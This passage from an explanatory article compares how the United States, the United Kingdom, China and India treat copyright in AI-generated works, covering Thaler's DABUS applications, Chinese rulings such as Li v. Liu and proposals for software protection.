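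Economic theory mostly supports the Copyright Office's position for works that are cheap to make. Copyright makes the public pay more for access, which is worthwhile if it leads to works that nobody would otherwise have made. People need little incentive to generate a picture that takes a few seconds. The case for protection is stronger for expensive projects, but their makers usually write, edit or arrange enough to earn some copyright anyway.

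No known study has tested any of this by measuring what people produce with and without copyright protection. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025) is a collection of economists' work edited by the U.S. Copyright Office's chief economist. One chapter covers whether AI works should have copyright and how far they displace demand for human works. The collection is meant to give "direction for economic research", according to its subtitle, and Lutes said when the Office announced it that economists "have only just begun" to explore the subject.

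### Proposals for Congress

As of early December 2026, no known bill in Congress would give AI output copyright or a new right of its own. The U.S. Copyright Office is not persuaded that AI output needs more protection, and scholars have made most of the proposals, chiefly about software.

Lee suggests a limited new right for vibe-coded programs if thin copyright proves inadequate. He wants it to reward companies that employ human creators instead of automating programming completely. Sonali Maitra, also at Stanford, would instead remove computer programs from copyright. In the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Maitra on Code Without Copyright* (2026), she argues that the incentives to develop software never came from copyright, and that it is now very hard to tell which lines of code have an author. Under her proposal, owners of older code would keep a right to payment for a limited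 time but could no longer forbid copying.

The growth of AI coding lends some support to Maitra's point about incentives, since companies have kept investing in code they may not own. But much of that code is secret, and the companies may be relying on that secrecy. Her proposal would harm them less than it would harm copyleft projects, which publish their code and have only copyright to enforce their terms. She argues, however, that open source would survive and be better off.

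## How the United Kingdom, China and India answer the same question

In his reply to the government's brief, Abbott told the justices that China and the United Kingdom already allow copyright in AI-generated works, and that this puts Americans at a competitive disadvantage. As evidence, he quoted a British statute and an article about a Chinese court. He did not mention India, where Thaler had been trying to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" since 2022.

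A foreign law helps Thaler's case only if it protects a work that no human created. To support his main theory, it would also have to treat the machine as the author.

### The United Kingdom

When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work with no human author, section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as its author. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this will usually be whoever typed the prompt if the work was made with a general-purpose AI system. For Thaler's picture, it would presumably be Thaler, who built and ran the system.

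British law therefore comes close to giving Thaler the result he wanted, but it names a person as the author. It is also weak evidence for his reading of the American statute, because Parliament wrote an express rule for works with no human author and Congress never has.

The protection lasts 50 years from creation, while ordinary British copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. If an illustrator generates one picture and draws another in 2026, then dies in 2070, her copyright in the generated picture ends in 2076 and her copyright in the drawn one ends in 2140.

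Lord Young of Graffham, the minister responsible for the 1988 bill, called it the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted people to invest in AI systems with confidence. The section was also meant to cover material such as weather maps and statistical data, whose legal position was unclear. The UK Government now doubts both reasons, because AI systems can produce creative work in large quantities at little cost and a separate database right probably covers much of that data.

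Another problem is that section 9(3) covers only original works, and the test for originality has changed since 1988. A work must now be its author's "own intellectual creation", meaning it must express the author's creative choices and personal touch. A work with no human author seems unable to meet that test, so read literally, the section protects nothing. The UK government thinks a court would be unlikely to go that far, since Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect, but it admits that no case explains how a wholly machine-made work could be original.

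The UK government has proposed removing the protection. Most people who answered its consultation question on this supported removal, including 78% of online respondents, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. Most of the responses to the consultation came from copyright owners and the creative industries, so that figure doesn't measure public opinion. The lack of evidence that anyone uses the protection is a better reason to remove it.

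Ministers have not yet acted on the proposal to remove section 9(3). Slaughter and May's *UK Government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* describes removal as a preference, not a final decision, and Artquest's *Copyright and AI progress* says that the government has deferred it while it monitors how people use the section. In July, Mishcon de Reya (2026) still said that the government intended to remove the section. No repeal was known as of early December 2026, so the section remains in force.

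Abbott was therefore right when he said in February that the provision existed. But he did not tell the justices that the British government had favored abolishing it since December 2024, when it opened its consultation.

British users of AI would still have some protection if section 9(3) were removed. AI-assisted works would keep ordinary copyright if a person supplied the creative expression. British law also protects sound recordings and films as investments, whether or not anyone was creative. A recording of birdsong therefore has copyright, and so does a recording of an AI-generated song, even if nobody owns the tune.

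### China

China has no equivalent of section 9(3). Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright* explains that Article 3 of China's Copyright Law protects original "intellectual expressions" in literature, art and science that can take a tangible form. Chinese courts have to decide whether an AI-generated image fits that general definition.

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) was the first Chinese judgment to find copyright in an AI-generated image. The plaintiff, Li, made the image with Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and posted it on social media. According to CMS's *Li v Liu, 27 November 2023*, Liu used the image without permission, and with Li's watermark cropped out, to illustrate an article on another platform.

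The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image* reports that Li won because the judges found "a certain degree of intellectual investment" in his choice of prompts, his settings and his design of the final image. They concluded that the image reflected his "aesthetic choice and personal judgment". They also said courts should decide later disputes case by case.

Baker Botts' *Chinese Court Recognizes User as Copyright Owner of AI-generated Content* reports that the court treated Li, the user, as the copyright owner rather than Stable Diffusion. Because the judgment is about an AI-assisted work, it does little for Thaler, who told the US Copyright Office that his machine had worked autonomously. It would have been useful to Jason Allen in Colorado, because the Beijing judges gave weight to the kind of choices that the Office dismisses as mere ideas.

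In March 2025, Abbott reported that another Chinese court had found copyright in AI-generated images, and quoted the court as saying that such images "are eligible for copyright protection". "Eligible" is accurate, but his article left out what a user has to show. Three other rulings from around that time went against the person claiming copyright.

In March 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, refused copyright protection in what lawyers call the butterfly chairs case. The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China* reports that the court ruled out copyright for images made solely by entering prompts and required an individual creative contribution. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) describes the decision as closer to American practice.

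The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected another user's copyright claim in a case reported in 2025. The plaintiff did not produce the original prompts but tried to recreate the image during the lawsuit. According to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, the judges called this an "after-the-fact simulation" that did not prove how the plaintiff had made the image. A user who claims copyright has to provide evidence of their thinking, their prompts and how they selected and modified the results. A higher court upheld the decision. Allen might have lost in Beijing too, since he refused to show the Copyright Office his prompts.

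The third refusal, from a Shanghai court on 6 November 2025, concerned copyright in prompts. City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling* reports that a cultural company wrote Midjourney prompts in 2022, specifying elements such as an Art Nouveau style. The defendant copied them and generated similar images. Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) explains that the company tried to stop the use of those images by claiming copyright in its prompts. It lost because the prompts lacked originality, according to MLex's *Chinese court rejects copyright claims over AI prompts in landmark case*. The ruling doesn't decide whether the company could have held copyright in its own images.

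No known Chinese judgment from 2026 has changed this approach. The courts may disagree about how much a user has to do, or the losing plaintiffs may have had worse evidence, but the judges looked for the user's own creative contribution. Someone who left a generator running overnight and claimed whatever it produced could not show such a contribution.

### India

Thaler's Indian application named DABUS as the author of "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and Thaler as the owner, while his American application had credited the picture to the Creativity Machine. The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, rejected the Indian application on 31 August 2026, after three hearings in which Abbott took part. But the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) is better for Thaler than any American ruling, because Pandit found that the picture was original and that Thaler could be its author.

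Section 2(d)(vi) of India's Copyright Act, which Parliament added in 1994, defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the ...". Thaler argued that DABUS was the immediate cause of the picture and that he was only an "upstream" cause. He had trained the system on photographs he took and on thesaurus entries and English sentences he had selected. He had also written short descriptions connecting the words to the pictures. DABUS then produced the image without a text prompt or human intervention. He had offered the US Copyright Office no such evidence.

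Pandit used these facts to identify Thaler as the author. Thaler had designed and configured the system, supplied its material and started the process that led to this picture. DABUS had not chosen its own design, training or inputs. Pandit reasoned that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work" and that, under the statute, the author is the person who caused the work, not the machine that carried out the last step.

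To explain the idea, the Registrar in New Delhi drew on *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*, an American case from 2000 about a consultant on the film *Malcolm X*. That decision quotes an old description of an author as the "inventive or master mind", which Thaler had cited with approval in Washington. The Registrar applied the description to Thaler himself, even though Thaler didn't want to be the author.

Thaler also argued that "person" could include a machine, because Indian law allows a company to be the author of a film. Pandit replied that a company, unlike DABUS, is already a legal person that can own property and make contracts. Thaler had also compared DABUS to a Hindu deity, since Indian law treats some idols as legal persons that act through human representatives. He later dropped the comparison and accepted that DABUS could not own or transfer anything.

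That concession defeated his claim to ownership, because Indian copyright ordinarily belongs first to the author. If DABUS were the author, Thaler would need an exception in the Act or a written assignment. No exception applied, and DABUS could not sign an assignment. Pandit also held that owning a computer does not by itself give someone the copyright in everything it generates. American judges and officials had raised similar problems.

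At a hearing on 24 June, Pandit gave Thaler the chance to name himself as the author. Thaler would agree only if the register also recognized DABUS as the system that generated the picture. He argued that he would otherwise get credit for a picture he had not directly created and might not have had the skill to make. Pandit would not accept the condition or rewrite the application for him, but left Thaler free to seek registration as the author and to ask separately for a neutral note about DABUS. As the author, Thaler would ordinarily also be the first owner.

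A human applicant in India could therefore claim copyright in a whole picture without choosing any shape or color in it. The US Copyright Office would almost certainly refuse such a claim. Thaler's photographs might help him in the United States only if their expression were still visible in the result, as Kashtanova's drawing was in "Rose Enigma".

Pandit avoided the British problem with originality by treating originality and authorship as separate questions. He asked whether the picture had some creative character and was not a copy, and then who had caused it. This makes section 2(d)(vi) workable. But it is hard to reconcile with his statement that the expression must originate from the author and display the author's skill and judgment, because he accepted that the composition came from DABUS's internal processes.

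The order is also unclear about what other users would have to do to qualify as authors. Pandit wrote that "creative control" was not an extra requirement, but later described the author as the person who exercised such control and made the "proximate and material arrangements" for the work. Designing a system does not make someone the author without a connection to the particular picture. Most people who use AI did not build or train the software, and Patel (2026) doubts in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users* that the ruling will help those who only write prompts or select and edit results. Pandit confined his decision to Thaler's application and did not rule on such cases.

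Thaler has appealed. On 26 November 2026 the Delhi High Court asked the Registrar to respond and set the next hearing for March 2027, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*. For now, none of the three countries accepts a machine as an author. India rejected the idea when Thaler proposed it, British law assigns authorship to a person, and the Chinese courts that granted protection credited the user.

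### Copying across borders

The UK Government explains that countries that join copyright treaties automatically protect one another's creators, each under its own law, and that an owner who wants to stop copying in another country has to rely on that country's law.

Suppose a designer in Beijing makes a poster with an image generator. She writes and revises dozens of prompts, adjusts the settings and keeps a record of every step, but does not edit the result. A company then copies the poster without her permission.

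| Where the company copies it | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Beijing | Infringement, if her records show enough creative choices |
| London | Probably infringement, because of her own choices or section 9(3) |
| New Delhi | Uncertain, because she did not build or train the system |
| New York | No infringement, if courts accept the Copyright Office's view of prompts |

She could still sue in New York, and she might not have to apply to register the poster with the Copyright Office first. The requirement to register before suing applies only to United States works, and a poster published only in China is not one. But the judge would apply the American Copyright Act, under which a Beijing judgment in her favor would not make her an author.

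The company could also infringe copyright by importing its posters into Britain to sell, even if they were legal to print and sell in New York. Britain treats commercial importers as infringers if they know, or have reason to believe, that the copies they are bringing in are infringing.

These rules weaken Abbott's argument about competition. An American designer who made the same poster in the same way could generally claim the same protection in Beijing and London as a local designer, and the Beijing designer would have no better claim in New York than the American. Protection depends on where the copying happens, not on the designer's nationality. Abbott's complaint still has some basis, because a business that sells mostly to Americans has less protection at home than a similar Chinese business might have in China.

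It is unclear whether that difference discourages investment. The British government notes that the United States and China both attract more AI investment than the United Kingdom, although neither has a special rule for computer-generated works. Many other things affect where companies invest, so the comparison doesn't prove that copyright makes no difference. But Britain has had section 9(3) since 1988, and the government has found little evidence that it has helped.
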